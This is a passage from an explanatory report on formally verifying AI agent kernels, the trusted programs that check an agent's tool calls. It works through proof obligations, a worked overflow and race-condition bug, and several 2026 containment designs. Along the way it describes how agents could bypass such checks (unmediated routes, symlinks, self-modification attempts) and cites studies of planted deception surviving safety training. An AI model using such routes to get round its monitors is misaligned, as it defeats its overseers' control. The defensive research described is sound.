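# Formal verification of AI agent kernels: proof obligations, fixed code and the limits of proof

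## What an agent kernel is and what it means to verify one

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools such as a file system, a web browser, a company database or a payment service. An agent kernel is a trusted program that checks every action the model proposes against a set of rules, and allows or refuses it before it can take effect. Formal verification means proving mathematically, in a form that a computer can check, that a program meets a precise statement of what it must do. Verifying an agent kernel therefore means proving that it never allows an action that breaks the rules, whatever actions the agent proposes, in any order and with any arguments.

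Researchers are interested in verifying agent kernels largely because it is difficult to prove anything about the model itself. Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, point out that the usual safety methods, such as alignment training or reading a model's written reasoning, rest on properties of learned behaviour that nobody can formally verify. An agent kernel, by contrast, is conventional software, and computer scientists have been proving properties of such software for decades.

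### How an agent acts

A language model only produces text. To let it do more, a developer sends it a list of tools along with the prompt, with each tool's name, description and argument format. The model can then answer with a tool call, a short structured message that contains the tool's name, an identifier and the arguments, such as a recipient and an amount. The application, which is ordinary software, reads that message and runs the tool. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model "never runs anything on its own". The application then adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model, which may call another tool. This repeats until the model stops calling tools. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same cycle in five steps and lists issuing refunds among the things a tool might do.

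The agent kernel sits between the model's request and its effect. Refusing a request is technically simple. The format in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* lets the application return an error message instead of a result, so the model can read that, for example, a payment did not go through, and continue.

However, Anthropic runs web search, code execution and a few other tools on its own servers, and the operation has usually finished by the time the developer's application sees the call. An agent kernel inside that application cannot examine these calls one by one, so the developer can only decide whether to switch the tool on.

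### Other programs with the same name

"Kernel" has two older meanings in computing, and both turn up in the literature on verified agents.

An operating-system kernel, such as Linux, is the privileged program that manages the hardware and keeps running programs apart. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) places an agent kernel on top of it. The operating-system kernel still controls memory, devices and low-level isolation, while the agent kernel controls who may act on whose behalf, what content may reach the model and what each tool may do. The work is divided this way because an operating-system kernel handles system calls, the low-level requests by which a program opens a file or sends data over a network. At that level, a payment of 5 looks much the same as a payment of 5,000, because in both cases an authorised program sends some encrypted bytes to an authorised address. An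 agent kernel can tell the two payments apart, but it cannot control a program that bypasses it, so it depends on the layers below to block other routes. Moon and Varshney likewise recommend running their verified layer above a sandbox, which limits the damage if something underneath fails.

The last sense of "kernel" comes from logic. A proof assistant is a program in which people, and lately AI systems, write formal proofs; Lean, Rocq and Isabelle are the best known. Each contains a small core program that accepts or rejects the finished proof. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) calls this program Lean's "small trusted kernel"; this report calls it the proof checker. A single project can involve two of the three kinds of kernel. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), for example, Rocq's proof checker validates a proof about the operating-system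 kernel of xv6, a small teaching system.

### The reference monitor

Engineers judge a program of this kind by a standard much older than AI agents. James Anderson set it out in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972) for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. He was concerned about a malicious user with a legitimate account who writes programs to take over the machine. Teams of testers had tried to break into the systems of the day and, as far as he knew, had always succeeded. He thought a failed attempt would have shown only that one team had found no flaw.

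His alternative was the reference monitor, an idea he credited to Lampson, Graham and Denning. Every time a program tries to use another program, a piece of data or a device, a mechanism looks up whether the user behind it has permission for that kind of use. Anderson attached three requirements to the mechanism:

- It must always be invoked. If some group of programs escapes the check, then those programs have become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same requirements themselves.
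- It must be tamper-proof. Anderson thought this one obvious, since nobody can vouch for a check that someone else is able to alter.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise there is no way to know that it works correctly in all cases, and so no basis for certifying the system. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, equates this with being "capable of being proved to be correct".

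He then checked a commercial operating system of the time, Honeywell's GCOS III, against the list. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, even when working on a user's behalf, so the check was not always invoked. If the whole operating system were counted as the mechanism, it would have 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely.

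Anderson called the software part of the mechanism a "security kernel", and the agent kernel is a descendant of it. His requirements also correspond to the main questions about verifying an agent kernel. "Always invoked" applies to the running system, but proof obligations must also be impossible to skip during development, because the proof protects nobody if a developer can ship a new version without proving it. "Tamper-proof" raises the question of whether the code must stay fixed after verification, since a proof about one version does not automatically hold for the next. "Small" concerns the trusted computing base, which is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold, including the proof's assumptions.

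Agent developers have found the three requirements hard to meet. Many agents rely on rules in the prompt ("never spend more than 100"). Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Ring-0 by Default* that such rules meet none of the requirements, so the monitor has to sit outside the model. *Kairos* (2026) presents such a monitor. It is designed to run on every incoming and outgoing event, but the paper assumes that it is tamper-proof and small.

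Even the seemingly routine requirement that a check cover every route from agent to system can go wrong. The first version of *Governed MCP* (2026), about an operating system that hosts agents, claimed that a check covered all 123 routes. The author has since withdrawn that claim. A recount using a rebuilt test found 59 routes, of which 43 had a check. The author still claims full coverage for the agent's tool calls, but not for the lower-level system calls.

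### A gate that lets an agent spend 100

A specification is a formal statement of what a program must do or must never do. If an agent can buy things and its owner wants it to spend at most 100 in total, the specification is that the total paid out never exceeds 100.

The gate stores one number, *spent*, which starts at 0. When a request for an amount *r* arrives, the gate computes *spent* + *r*. If the sum is at most 100, it pays *r* and stores the sum in *spent*. Otherwise, it refuses the request and changes nothing. Monitors for agents commonly work this way. For example, *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) applies Anderson's reference monitor to tool calls. The monitor suspends the call, works out what state the call would lead to, and then either blocks the call or commits the change.

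The specification is about money, but *spent* is only the gate's record of it. The mathematical model therefore needs another number, *paid*, for the money that has actually left the account, though the program does not have to store this number.

An invariant is a property that holds at the start and that every step preserves. The obvious candidate is *paid* ≤ 100, the specification itself, but it turns out to be too weak. Nothing in it excludes a state where *paid* is 100 and *spent* is 0, and from that state the gate would happily approve another 50. The gate never actually gets into such a state. The proof still has to rule it out, which takes a stronger invariant:

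*paid* = *spent*, and *spent* ≤ 100.

A proof obligation is a logical statement that somebody must prove before the program counts as meeting its specification. The gate has two:

- Initial state: the invariant holds when *paid* and *spent* are both 0.
- Each step: if the invariant holds, and a request arrives for any whole amount *r* of zero or more, then the invariant still holds after the gate has dealt with the request.

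The invariant clearly holds in the initial state. The step has two cases. If *spent* + *r* is at most 100, both numbers grow by *r*, so they stay equal and within the limit. If it is more than 100, neither number changes, so the invariant still holds. By induction, the invariant holds after any number of requests, and the specification follows from it.

This argument is strong mainly because it covers "any whole amount". The proof assumes nothing about why the model requested the money, so it holds whether the model is careful, confused or tricked by a stranger. Moon and Varshney's method, containment verification, extends this reasoning from a single amount to everything an agent can request.

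A real gate is longer than this because it also has to read messages, write a log and communicate with a bank. Engineers usually handle this extra detail with refinement, a proof that every behaviour of the detailed program is one that the simple model allows. The program's starting state must match the model's, and each step of the program must either match a step of the model or leave the model's state unchanged, as when the gate writes a line in its log and no money moves. Anderson asked for something similar in 1972, a proof that the model is secure and a demonstration that the implementation corresponds to it.

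People write such proofs in a proof assistant because long proofs contain mistakes. *The Proof*, Trustworthy Systems' account of the verified operating-system kernel seL4, explains that humans are good at creating proofs and computers are very good at checking them. A reader who trusts the proof checker needs to read the definitions, but does not need to read the proof or trust its author. Likewise, in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*, Lean checks that the conclusions follow from the definitions and assumptions, but not whether a deployed agent satisfies those assumptions. Lean could confirm both of the gate's obligations, but not that the agent has no other way to reach the bank account.

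### Two ways to overspend

The proof above is correct, and a programmer could still build a gate from it that pays out far more than 100.

Suppose the program stores its numbers in 8 bits, which can hold values from 0 to 255. A sum that goes past 255 starts again from 0. The agent has spent 90 and now asks for 200. The true sum is 290, but the machine stores 290 − 256 = 34. Since 34 is below the limit of 100, the request passes. The gate pays the 200 and records *spent* as 34. The account has now paid out 290, and the gate will still approve another 66.

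The proof missed this because it assumed that numbers can grow without limit. As Trustworthy Systems notes, machines usually have to fit a number into 32 or 64 bits. Numbers of that size still wrap around, but at a larger value. If the model includes machine arithmetic, the step obligation is false (*spent* = 90 and *r* = 200 is a counterexample), and no proof checker will accept a proof of it.

The choice of invariant also matters. After the faulty payment, *spent* is 34, so the statement "*spent* ≤ 100" is still true. If a developer had proved only that statement and left out *paid*, the gate would be broken even though the model of the machine was accurate and the proof was valid.

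The fix is to check whether *r* is at most 100 − *spent*. With 90 already spent, the gate compares 200 with 10 and refuses. The subtraction cannot go below zero, because the invariant guarantees that *spent* is never more than 100.

Testing every case would also have caught this fault with 8-bit numbers. There are 101 permitted values of *spent* and 256 possible requests, which makes 25,856 cases, and a computer can run them all in a moment. A 64-bit request has about 18 billion billion possible values, which is too many to test one by one, so ruling out the fault requires an argument that covers them all at once.

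The other failure involves no large numbers. Two requests for 60 arrive together when the agent has spent nothing, and the application handles them in parallel:

| Moment | Request A, for 60 | Request B, for 60 | *spent* | *paid* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reads *spent* as 0, passes | | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | | reads *spent* as 0, passes | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | pays 60, stores 60 | | 60 | 60 |
| 4 | | pays 60, stores 60 | 60 | 120 |

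Each check was right about the number it read. The agent has nevertheless spent 120, and the gate's record shows 60.

This situation can arise in ordinary use. OpenAI's guide says that one response from a model may contain several tool calls and advises developers to assume that it does. Developers can use a setting to limit the model to one call per turn, or have the application run the calls one after another, but the problem would return if two agents shared a budget.

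The original proof treated reading, checking and paying as a single indivisible step. In a model with concurrency, where several activities can interleave, the check and the payment are separate steps, and the proof fails when both requests have passed the check and neither has paid. The usual remedy is a lock, which makes request B wait until request A has finished. Proving that the lock works requires a logic that can handle interleaving, like the one in the xv6 work. Many verified models omit concurrency. Moon and Varshney list it among the things their model does not formalise, so a proof in that model would not reveal the double payment.

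A formal proof establishes "exactly what you have stated", as Trustworthy Systems puts it. There are three competing views of how much that is worth for an AI agent. Moon and Varshney hold that engineers can prove an agent kernel safe whatever the agent does, because the proof obligations already cover every request the agent could make. Others think that limiting requests is not enough and that the proofs must also cover an action's effects in the world, including what the 100 buys and whom it harms. Sceptics reply that proofs of programs guarantee less than they seem to, because each is about a model that people wrote, and the actual machine, the bank and the owner's wishes may differ from that model.

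## The view that a kernel can be proved safe whatever the agent does

Since nobody can verify an AI agent's model itself, Moon and Varshney propose to prove that the code around it is safe for every action the model could request. They want this code to work like an engineered fail-safe, which does not depend on the rest of the machine working properly. For example, gravity drops a nuclear reactor's control rods when the reactor loses active control, and a pressure relief valve opens at a set pressure, whatever made the pressure rise.

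Moon and Varshney first argue that the alternatives give weaker guarantees. An empirical guarantee covers the inputs that somebody has tried, as in red teaming, where testers attack a system to find its faults. A distributional guarantee covers inputs of a stipulated kind, and they think alignment training can reach this level at best, if its assumptions hold. A universal guarantee covers every possible input. They cite experiments in which deceptive behaviour planted in a model survived safety training, and others in which a model's written reasoning did not reflect how it had reached its answer. Protocols designed for a hostile model have reduced successful attacks without eliminating them. They conclude that no method applied to the model itself can show that a system is unable to do something, however hard it tries.

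They also argue that the boundary is the right place for a check. To steal model weights, wire money abroad, delete a database or disable its own monitoring, an agent has to act on something outside itself, and software controls each of those acts. If that software offers no action for deleting a database, the agent cannot request the deletion, however ingenious it is. The claim does not cover harms that consist only of text, such as lying to the user.

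### An agent with no code

Moon and Varshney write their proofs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The programmer states what must be true before and after each procedure runs, and the verifier tries to prove it. Moon and Varshney represent the model as a procedure with a name and a return type but no body. With no code to examine, the verifier must assume the procedure could return any value of its type. Verification researchers call this technique havoc.

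The return type, Action, lists every request the kernel lets the agent make, with its arguments. The payment gate from the previous section needs only one kind of action, a request for an amount *r*. If the gate works with 8-bit numbers, *r* can be any integer from 0 to 255. At each step, the proof represents the model only as one value of type Action.

The parser that turns the model's text into an Action lies outside the proof, but the proof assumes very little about it. Suppose the model writes 300, which is too large for 8 bits, and a faulty parser turns this into 44. The gate might then make a payment that nobody asked for, but the payment would still be within the limit of 100, because the proof covers a request for 44 like any other.

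### Two descriptions of one gate

The theorem compares two descriptions of the same agent kernel, a simple abstract model and a detailed concrete one. Each description is a labelled transition system, which has five parts:

- a set of states;
- a set of actions that the agent may request, which both descriptions share;
- a set of boundary events, meaning the things that the agent kernel does to the outside world;
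- a starting state;
- a rule that gives, for each state and action, the events and next states that can follow.

The rule must provide at least one outcome for every state and every action, so the model covers every request the agent can make. A refusal is also an outcome, and its event has no effect.

A trace lists the state, action and event at each step of one complete run of such a system. The havoc traces are the traces for all possible sequences of actions. They therefore include any sequence an agent produces, whether it chooses each action at random or after studying everything that has happened so far.

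The policy is a statement Π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s′*) that is true or false of a single step, where *s* is the state before the step, *a* the action, *e* the event and *s′* the state afterwards. It can express only boundary properties, since it refers to nothing except actions, their arguments, events and system state. For the payment gate, the two descriptions look like this:

| | Abstract model | Program |
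|---|---|---|
| State | *p*, a whole number of any size | *spent*, an 8-bit number |
| Starting state | *p* = 0 | *spent* = 0 |
| When it pays *r* | if *p* + *r* ≤ 100 | if *r* ≤ 100 − *spent* |
| Event | "pay *r*" or "nothing" | a transfer of *r*, or no transfer |
| Policy for each step | *p′* ≤ 100, and *p′* = *p* + the amount paid | *spent′* ≤ 100, and *spent′* = *spent* + the amount transferred |

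The second half of the policy ensures that the gate's record matches the money transferred. *spent* starts at 0 and grows at each step by exactly the amount transferred, so it always equals the sum of all transfers so far. The first half keeps that sum at or below 100. A policy that only required *spent* ≤ 100 would repeat the weak invariant of the previous section and permit a gate that pays out money without recording it.

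### The refinement conditions and the theorem

To connect the two descriptions, the person writing the proof chooses a relation R between their states and a relation Q between their events. For the gate, R holds when *p* = *spent* and *spent* ≤ 100. Q pairs "pay *r*" with a transfer of *r*, and "nothing" with no transfer. The program refines the abstract model if three conditions hold:

- R1 (initial state): R holds between the two starting states.
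- R2 (step simulation): whenever R holds between two states and the program takes a step, the abstract model can take a step for the same action, with an event that Q pairs with the program's event, and R holds between the new states.
- R3 (safety preservation): for every such pair of steps, if the abstract step obeys the abstract policy, then the program's step obeys the program's policy.

The gate satisfies all three. Both numbers start at 0, which gives R1. For R2, suppose that *p* and *spent* are equal and at most 100 when a request for *r* arrives. The subtraction 100 − *spent* cannot go below zero, so the program's test and the model's test give the same result. If the request passes, both pay and both numbers grow by *r*, to a total of at most 100. Otherwise, neither pays and the numbers stay the same. R3 then follows because the two policies impose the same requirements when the numbers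 are equal.

Moon and Varshney's soundness theorem has two premises. The first is that the abstract model obeys its policy at every step of every havoc trace, and the second is that the program refines the abstract model. If both are true, every step of the program obeys the program's policy, whatever agent makes the requests.

The proof is by induction on the number of steps, for any agent and any run of the program with that agent. By R1, the two descriptions start in matching states. If they match after some number of steps and the agent requests its next action, the program takes a step, and by R2 there is an abstract step for the same action that leads to matching states again. Repeating this builds an abstract run that matches the real one at every step and has exactly the actions the agent chose. The havoc traces contain every sequence of actions, so this abstract run is one of them.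 By the first premise, each of its steps obeys the abstract policy, and by R3 that result also holds for the program.

The proof takes a paragraph in the paper, and most of the work is establishing its premises for a particular program. Trying to do so exposes the error in the faulty 8-bit gate. With 90 already spent, the gate transfers another 200. The abstract model rejects that request, so it has no matching step. R2 therefore fails, and Dafny would not accept a proof of it.

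The theorem covers only safety. A gate that refused every request would satisfy the policy, since its total would stay at 0. The developer has to find out separately whether an agent behind a verified gate can still do useful work.

### From modelled events to real effects

The theorem itself is about events in a mathematical model. Moon and Varshney add a corollary for the deployed system, that every externally visible effect obeys the policy if each one corresponds to an event in the concrete model. They call this condition effect exclusivity. It is a version of complete mediation, the requirement that every effect passes through the check, and it goes back to Anderson's rule that the mechanism must always be invoked.

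Nobody proves this condition in Dafny. If the agent can open a web browser in which its owner has saved a credit card, it can spend money without any transfer event. The theorem about the gate would remain true, but the owner could lose more than 100.

After verification, people still have to trust the following:

- the policy itself;
- the relations that match the program's states and events with the abstract model's;
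- the assumption that every real effect appears in the model as an event;
- Dafny's verifier, and the compiler that turns Dafny code into Python;
- the parser and the small piece of connecting code that supply actions while the system runs.

The model, its training and its prompts are not on the list.

According to Moon and Varshney, a deployed system can therefore fail in three ways. The refinement proof may not go through, which Dafny reports. Dafny does not report the other two failures, in which an effect reaches the world by a route the model leaves out or the policy does not express what its authors wanted.

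Moon and Varshney claim that the guarantee does not weaken as models become more capable. This is true of the theorem, because a more capable agent still has to choose from the same set of actions. It is less clear for the deployed system, because a more capable agent is more likely to find any route around the agent kernel. They accept that such a gap can defeat a verified layer, but reply that engineers can audit and repair conventional code, whereas the assumptions behind methods that work on the model become harder to check as models improve. That is a good reason to prefer assumptions about conventional code, but someone still has to make them true.

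### What the PocketFlow proof covers

Moon and Varshney tested the method on PocketFlow, an open-source framework for building agents. Its developer describes it as 100 lines long. In PocketFlow, an agent is a graph of nodes connected by labelled arrows. Each node does a piece of work and then emits an action, and a small dispatch loop follows the arrow labelled with that action. PocketFlow was a convenient first case because LangChain and other large frameworks have the same kind of loop.

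The verified version offers four kinds of action. Its policy permits a file read only inside a configured workspace folder, a tool call only if the tool is on an approved list, and a further step only while the agent is within a fixed limit on steps. Three invariants follow for everything the loop records:

- every path it has read starts with the path of the workspace folder;
- every tool it has called is on the approved list;
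- the step count never exceeds the maximum.

As with the gate, these statements are too weak to prove by themselves, so the proof uses a stronger invariant that adds bookkeeping conditions, such as the length of the recorded history matching the step counter. One lemma proves R1 for the starting state, another proves R2 for every step, and a final lemma combines them to prove the three invariants for a run of any length. Language models wrote the specifications and proofs, and Dafny accepted all the final obligations, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through the graph.

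Moon and Varshney believe their proof is the first deductive verification of an agent framework. It covers a formal model of the dispatch loop written in Dafny, which the Dafny compiler translates into the Python that runs. They trust the compiler to preserve the meaning of the code. To check this, they fed the compiled program streams of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events. They class this evidence as empirical, since it covers only the sequences they tried. They also say the theorem establishes safety for the formal model of the loop, not for the running Python.

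The policy is also narrow. It checks whether a tool is on the approved list but doesn't limit what the agent may ask that tool to do. If the list included a payment tool, the three invariants would allow a payment of any size. The general theorem can handle arguments, so someone could add the gate's limit of 100 as a further policy and prove it, but the PocketFlow result contains no such rule. The invariant about files compares the beginning of a path with the workspace's path. The operating system determines which file the path leads to, and a link inside the workspace may point to a file outside it. The proof does not model the file system.

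The narrower the list of actions, the stronger a result like this is. Moon and Varshney warn that if one action is "run this command", the guarantee still allows anything that command can do. A proof would then show that the agent can only run commands, which on most computers excludes very little. A production framework would also need far more than PocketFlow's four actions. Each additional kind of action adds cases to the proof, and Moon and Varshney leave for future work whether the method scales to dozens of them.

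### Other designs from 2026

Several other groups have published agent kernels this year, and they use "verified" and "machine-checked" to mean very different things. *The Unfireable Safety Kernel* (Dobrin and Chmiel, 2026) puts the agent kernel in a separate process and prevents the agent from starting without it. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) presents PunkGo, which keeps a log of an agent's actions on its owner's computer. *Agenra* (2026) and *Tether* (2026) describe policy checkers written in Lean. AgentKernel, introduced in the previous section, is the layered design by Zou and colleagues.

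| Design | What a proof tool has checked | What the guarantee still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| PocketFlow (Moon and Varshney) | Every event in the model obeys the rules on reads, tools and steps | The policy, the compiler, the parser, and the absence of other routes |
| Unfireable Safety Kernel (Dobrin and Chmiel) | A logical model of failing closed, and one function with 12 possible inputs | Policy evaluation, signatures and the log, which have only been through tests |
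| PunkGo (Zhang) | Nothing yet; five invariants have proof sketches | The whole agent kernel, and the truth of what agents report |
| AgentKernel (Zou and colleagues) | Nothing yet; the invariants have informal arguments | A central registry, the adapters, the operating-system kernel, and two language-model classifiers |
| *Agenra* | Some of the checking functions that run, and some companion models | The compiler, labels on data sources, tool declarations, and hidden effects |
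| *Tether* | The policy engine | Correct inference of actions from system calls |

#### The Unfireable Safety Kernel

Dobrin and Chmiel focus on Moon and Varshney's assumption that the agent cannot bypass the check. Many commercial guardrails run in the same process as the agent, so code that the agent controls may be able to replace or skip them. Dobrin and Chmiel move the decision to a separate Rust program and place four checkpoints on the way to it, each of which can refuse an action. The agent does not start if the agent kernel is unreachable, and it stops taking consequential actions if the connection later fails for longer than a set time. An automatic check rejects any build that is missing a checkpoint.

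These arrangements address complete mediation directly, but they are engineering measures that no theorem covers. The machine-checked part is much smaller. One of the checkpoints contains a circuit breaker, which stops sending requests to a service after repeated failures. The breaker can be closed (requests pass), open (requests stop) or half-open (one trial request may pass). The verified function takes this state and two yes-or-no facts, whether a waiting period has ended and whether a trial request is already in progress, which gives 12 combinations. Using Kani, a tool that checks Rust code for all inputs within set bounds, Dobrin and Chmiel showed that the function lets a request through only if the breaker is closed, if it is open and the waiting period has ended, or if it is half-open with no trial request in progress.

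This proof applies to the code that runs, which is an advantage over a proof about a separate model. But there are only 12 cases, so an ordinary test can try them all, and Dobrin and Chmiel include such a test. They also used Z3, an automatic theorem prover, on a logical model of the checkpoints to prove that if a request passes under the fail-closed configuration, the agent kernel must have answered "allow" and no communication error can have occurred. This result doesn't establish that "allow" was the correct answer. The rule that limits payments to 100 would belong to the policy evaluation, which Dobrin and Chmiel state they have tested but not proved. They state the same about the signatures on decisions and the log.

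Dobrin and Chmiel ran an adversarial agent on a replica of a production system, where it attempted 1,000 modifications to its own software. The agent kernel blocked all 704 attempts on the safety-critical parts and allowed the other 296, which were harmless. A separate campaign of 6,240 authorisation requests produced no bypass. They describe these results as evidence about the kinds of attack they tried, not as a proof of completeness, and they have not yet commissioned an outside team to attack the system. Anderson's objection to relying on failed break-ins applies to these tests too.

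Moon and Varshney's work and this system complement each other. PocketFlow has a proof for the decision about each action, but relies on the assumption that there is no other route. Dobrin and Chmiel have worked extensively on closing the other routes, but have proved almost nothing about the decision.

#### PunkGo

PunkGo does a different job from the payment gate. For most actions, the agent acts first and then submits a report, and PunkGo checks the report's format and the agent's permissions before adding it to the log. The log uses a Merkle tree, a structure of hashes in which changing any entry also changes the value at the top, so anyone who has kept the earlier value can detect tampering. Zhang states five invariants:

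- the log only ever grows at the end;
- every action that passes the permission and budget checks appears in it;
- the value at the top of the tree matches the log's contents;
- actions outside an agent's permissions do not enter the log;
- no agent's budget of "energy", a measure of computing resources, falls below zero.

The energy budget resembles the payment gate. PunkGo reserves the energy an action needs before committing it, and a single component handles all commits in order. This rules out the double payment described earlier. In one test with a budget of 100, PunkGo accepted six actions that needed 15 each and refused the seventh because only 10 remained.

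The permission invariant is weaker than it first appears because it applies only to the log. If an agent pays someone it has no permission to pay and then reports the payment, PunkGo refuses the report, but the money has already gone. The refusal leaves no entry in the log. Zhang acknowledges that PunkGo records what agents claim to have done and leaves containing them to other software.

In the paper's list of contributions, Zhang describes PunkGo as having a "verified kernel", but the paper's first assumption is that the kernel's code is correct. Zhang leaves a machine-checked proof, using the Rust verification tool Verus, for future work. For now, "verified" means that Zhang has given five arguments on paper and that the kernel has passed a set of tests. One test altered an entry directly in the database and confirmed that its hash no longer matched. This shows that PunkGo can detect tampering,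 but somebody with full control of the computer can still rewrite the entire log, a case that Zhang excludes.

#### AgentKernel

Zou and colleagues' design covers more than any of the others, with invariants for agents' identities, incoming content, memory and tool use. One invariant is that an agent that delegates a task can never pass on more permissions than it has. AgentKernel compares the new agent's permissions with a signed certificate from the parent at each delegation, so the property should hold along a chain of any length. That argument would suit a proof assistant well, but Zou and colleagues say that none of their invariants has been mechanically verified and leave that work to later publications.

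A more basic difficulty is that two parts of AgentKernel are language models. One screens incoming content for hidden instructions, and the other judges whether an ambiguous or high-impact action fits the user's goal. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that both are inside the trusted computing base and that how well they resist attack in this use is still unknown. A guarantee that depends on these models therefore depends on learned behaviour, which Moon and Varshney set out to avoid.

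Their method suggests a remedy. A proof could treat each classifier like the agent, as a procedure with no body that may return any verdict. Anything still provable would then depend on AgentKernel's fixed rules and the limits it installs in the operating-system kernel before a tool runs. The classifiers could still catch bad actions that those rules allow, but the proof would not rely on them. Zou and colleagues similarly ask whether the fixed layers are expressive enough for the classifier that judges actions to be removed.

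#### Agenra and Tether

The two Lean projects resemble Moon and Varshney's work more closely, because Lean is a programming language as well as a proof assistant. A developer can write the checking function in Lean, prove facts about it and then compile it. Agenra controls tool calls in this way. Its proofs include results about ledgers with finite quotas, which are similar to the payment gate, and an automatic audit rejects unfinished proofs and any axioms the project has added. However, some of its proofs are about companion models rather than the functions that run, so a reader has to check which kind supports a particular claim.

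Tether addresses the case Moon and Varshney warn about, in which an agent can type commands into a terminal. The text of a command does not reliably show what it will do, so Tether runs the command on a layer that keeps its changes separate from the real files, and monitors its system calls. A local proxy intercepts its network requests. Tether uses these observations to infer a sequence of simple actions, such as reading, copying or uploading a file, and a policy engine verified in Lean decides whether the sequence is acceptable. The proof therefore has to cover only a short list of actions, even though the agent can type anything. The engine checks only the inferred actions, so a mistake in the inference could let a forbidden upload through without contradicting anything proved in Lean.

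## The view that proofs must cover effects in the world

Suppose an agent controls the pump that fills a village's water tank, and its agent kernel ensures that the pump never receives a command above 150 cubic metres an hour. Moon and Varshney's method could prove this for every possible agent, but the tank could still overflow, because even a permitted flow can overfill a tank that is nearly full. If the agent kernel also read the tank's gauge, the proof would cover only the reading, which might not match the actual water level.

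Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that for many purposes a proof has to cover outcomes as well as outputs. They think testing cannot replace such a proof. A self-driving car that covers a million miles without an intervention probably has a failure rate below one in a million miles, but only while conditions on the road stay as they were during the test. Other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to such cars. The main sources for this view are not independent, because the paper's 17 authors include Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who had made a related proposal a year earlier, and Nora Ammann, who now directs a British research programme on the same idea.

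### The three parts of a guarantee

Dalrymple and colleagues call a system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects in terms of that model;
- a verifier, which produces a proof certificate or a bound on the probability of failure.

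In the formal definition, a policy π gives the probabilities of the agent's next action after any history of observations and actions. The world model *m* takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification ψ assigns each pair (π, *m*) a number from 0 to 1, such as the probability that the tank never overflows. The verifier calculates or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the result falls in a permitted range.

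The world model returns a set of distributions because the odds of some outcomes are unknown. An engineer may know the most water a village can use in an hour without knowing how likely each amount is. The verifier then has to check every distribution in the set. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour this way, since they doubt that anyone can build an accurate and understandable model of people. Moon and Varshney treat the agent similarly, letting it return any action.

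The definition also requires the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification. This requirement is much broader than effect exclusivity, which concerns only the routes by which an action leaves the software.

### A certificate for a water pump

The figures in this example are invented. The tank overflows above 1,000 cubic metres, and the village loses water pressure if the tank holds less than 200. Once an hour, the agent reads the gauge and requests a pumping rate *u* between 0 and 150 cubic metres an hour. The world model has three assumptions:

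- the gauge reading *g* is within 10 cubic metres of the true volume *V*;
- the pump delivers between 90% and 110% of the requested rate;
- the village uses between 0 and 100 cubic metres an hour.

After an hour, the volume is therefore at least *V* + 0.9*u* − 100 and at most *V* + 1.1*u*. The specification is that *V* always stays between 200 and 1,000.

The payment gate could refuse any request safely, because refusing left the money where it was. If this gate keeps refusing and leaves the pump off, the village empties the tank. Dalrymple and colleagues make the same point about a self-driving car, whose controller nobody can safely switch off on the road, and they ask for a trustworthy backup system. The gate accepts the agent's request only if it passes two tests:

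- *g* + 10 + 1.1*u* ≤ 1,000, so the tank cannot overflow;
- *g* − 10 + 0.9*u* − 100 ≥ 200, so the tank cannot run too low.

If either test fails, the backup takes over for the hour. It runs the pump at 150 if the reading is below 500 and switches it off otherwise.

For example, if the gauge reads 900 and the agent requests 100, the first sum is 1,020, so the backup switches the pump off. If the gauge reads 280 and the agent requests 0 to save electricity, the second sum is 170, so the backup runs the pump at full rate.

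The invariant is 200 ≤ *V* ≤ 1,000. If the agent's request passes, the two tests guarantee the invariant for the next hour. If the backup runs the pump, the tank holds less than 510 and gains at most 165, so it stays below 675. The volume cannot fall, because at least 135 flows in and at most 100 flows out. If the backup switches the pump off, the tank holds at least 490 and loses at most 100, which leaves at least 390. The limits also hold during the hour, because the highest and lowest possible volumes change linearly, so it is enough to check the start and end of the hour.

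A certificate would contain the world model, the specification, the code of the gate and its backup, and this proof. Its numbers have different origins:

| Number | Origin |
|---|---|
| Capacity of 1,000 | A survey of the tank |
| Minimum of 200 | A decision about acceptable pressure, informed by measurements of the pipes |
| Gauge error of 10 | Calibration |
| Pump output of 90% to 110% | Tests of the pump, which will wear |
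| Village use of 0 to 100 | Meter records |
| Results such as 675 and 390 | Logic, given the other numbers |

A proof checker could confirm only the last row. If a water main bursts and 300 cubic metres an hour escape, the tank may run dry, but the theorem is still true because it applies only when the outflow is at most 100.

Dalrymple and colleagues propose including this kind of doubt in the guarantee. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe in the model stays safe for *n* steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose the water company puts ε at 1 in 100,000 per hour. The guaranteed probability of staying safe for a year (8,760 hours) is then only about 92%. To reach 99.9%, the company would have to show that the model fails at most once in about 8.8 million hours, or 1,000 years. No single tank has records that long, so the company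 would have to base the figure partly on data from other tanks and on engineering judgement.

They also recommend checking the model while the system runs. In the earlier example, the gauge read 280 and the backup ran the pump at full rate. An hour later, the reading should be at least 295, even allowing for both gauge errors. A reading of 260 would prove that one of the assumptions is false. Such a warning lets the company act before the tank is empty, but it does not help if the gauge is stuck at a plausible value.

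### Levels of assurance

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part on its own scale, by how much safety it would provide if someone managed to build it. Level 3 on one scale therefore does not correspond to Level 3 on another.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions are implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Human judges' intuitions | Improvised tests |
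| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, tested against human-made ones | Natural language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standard tests |
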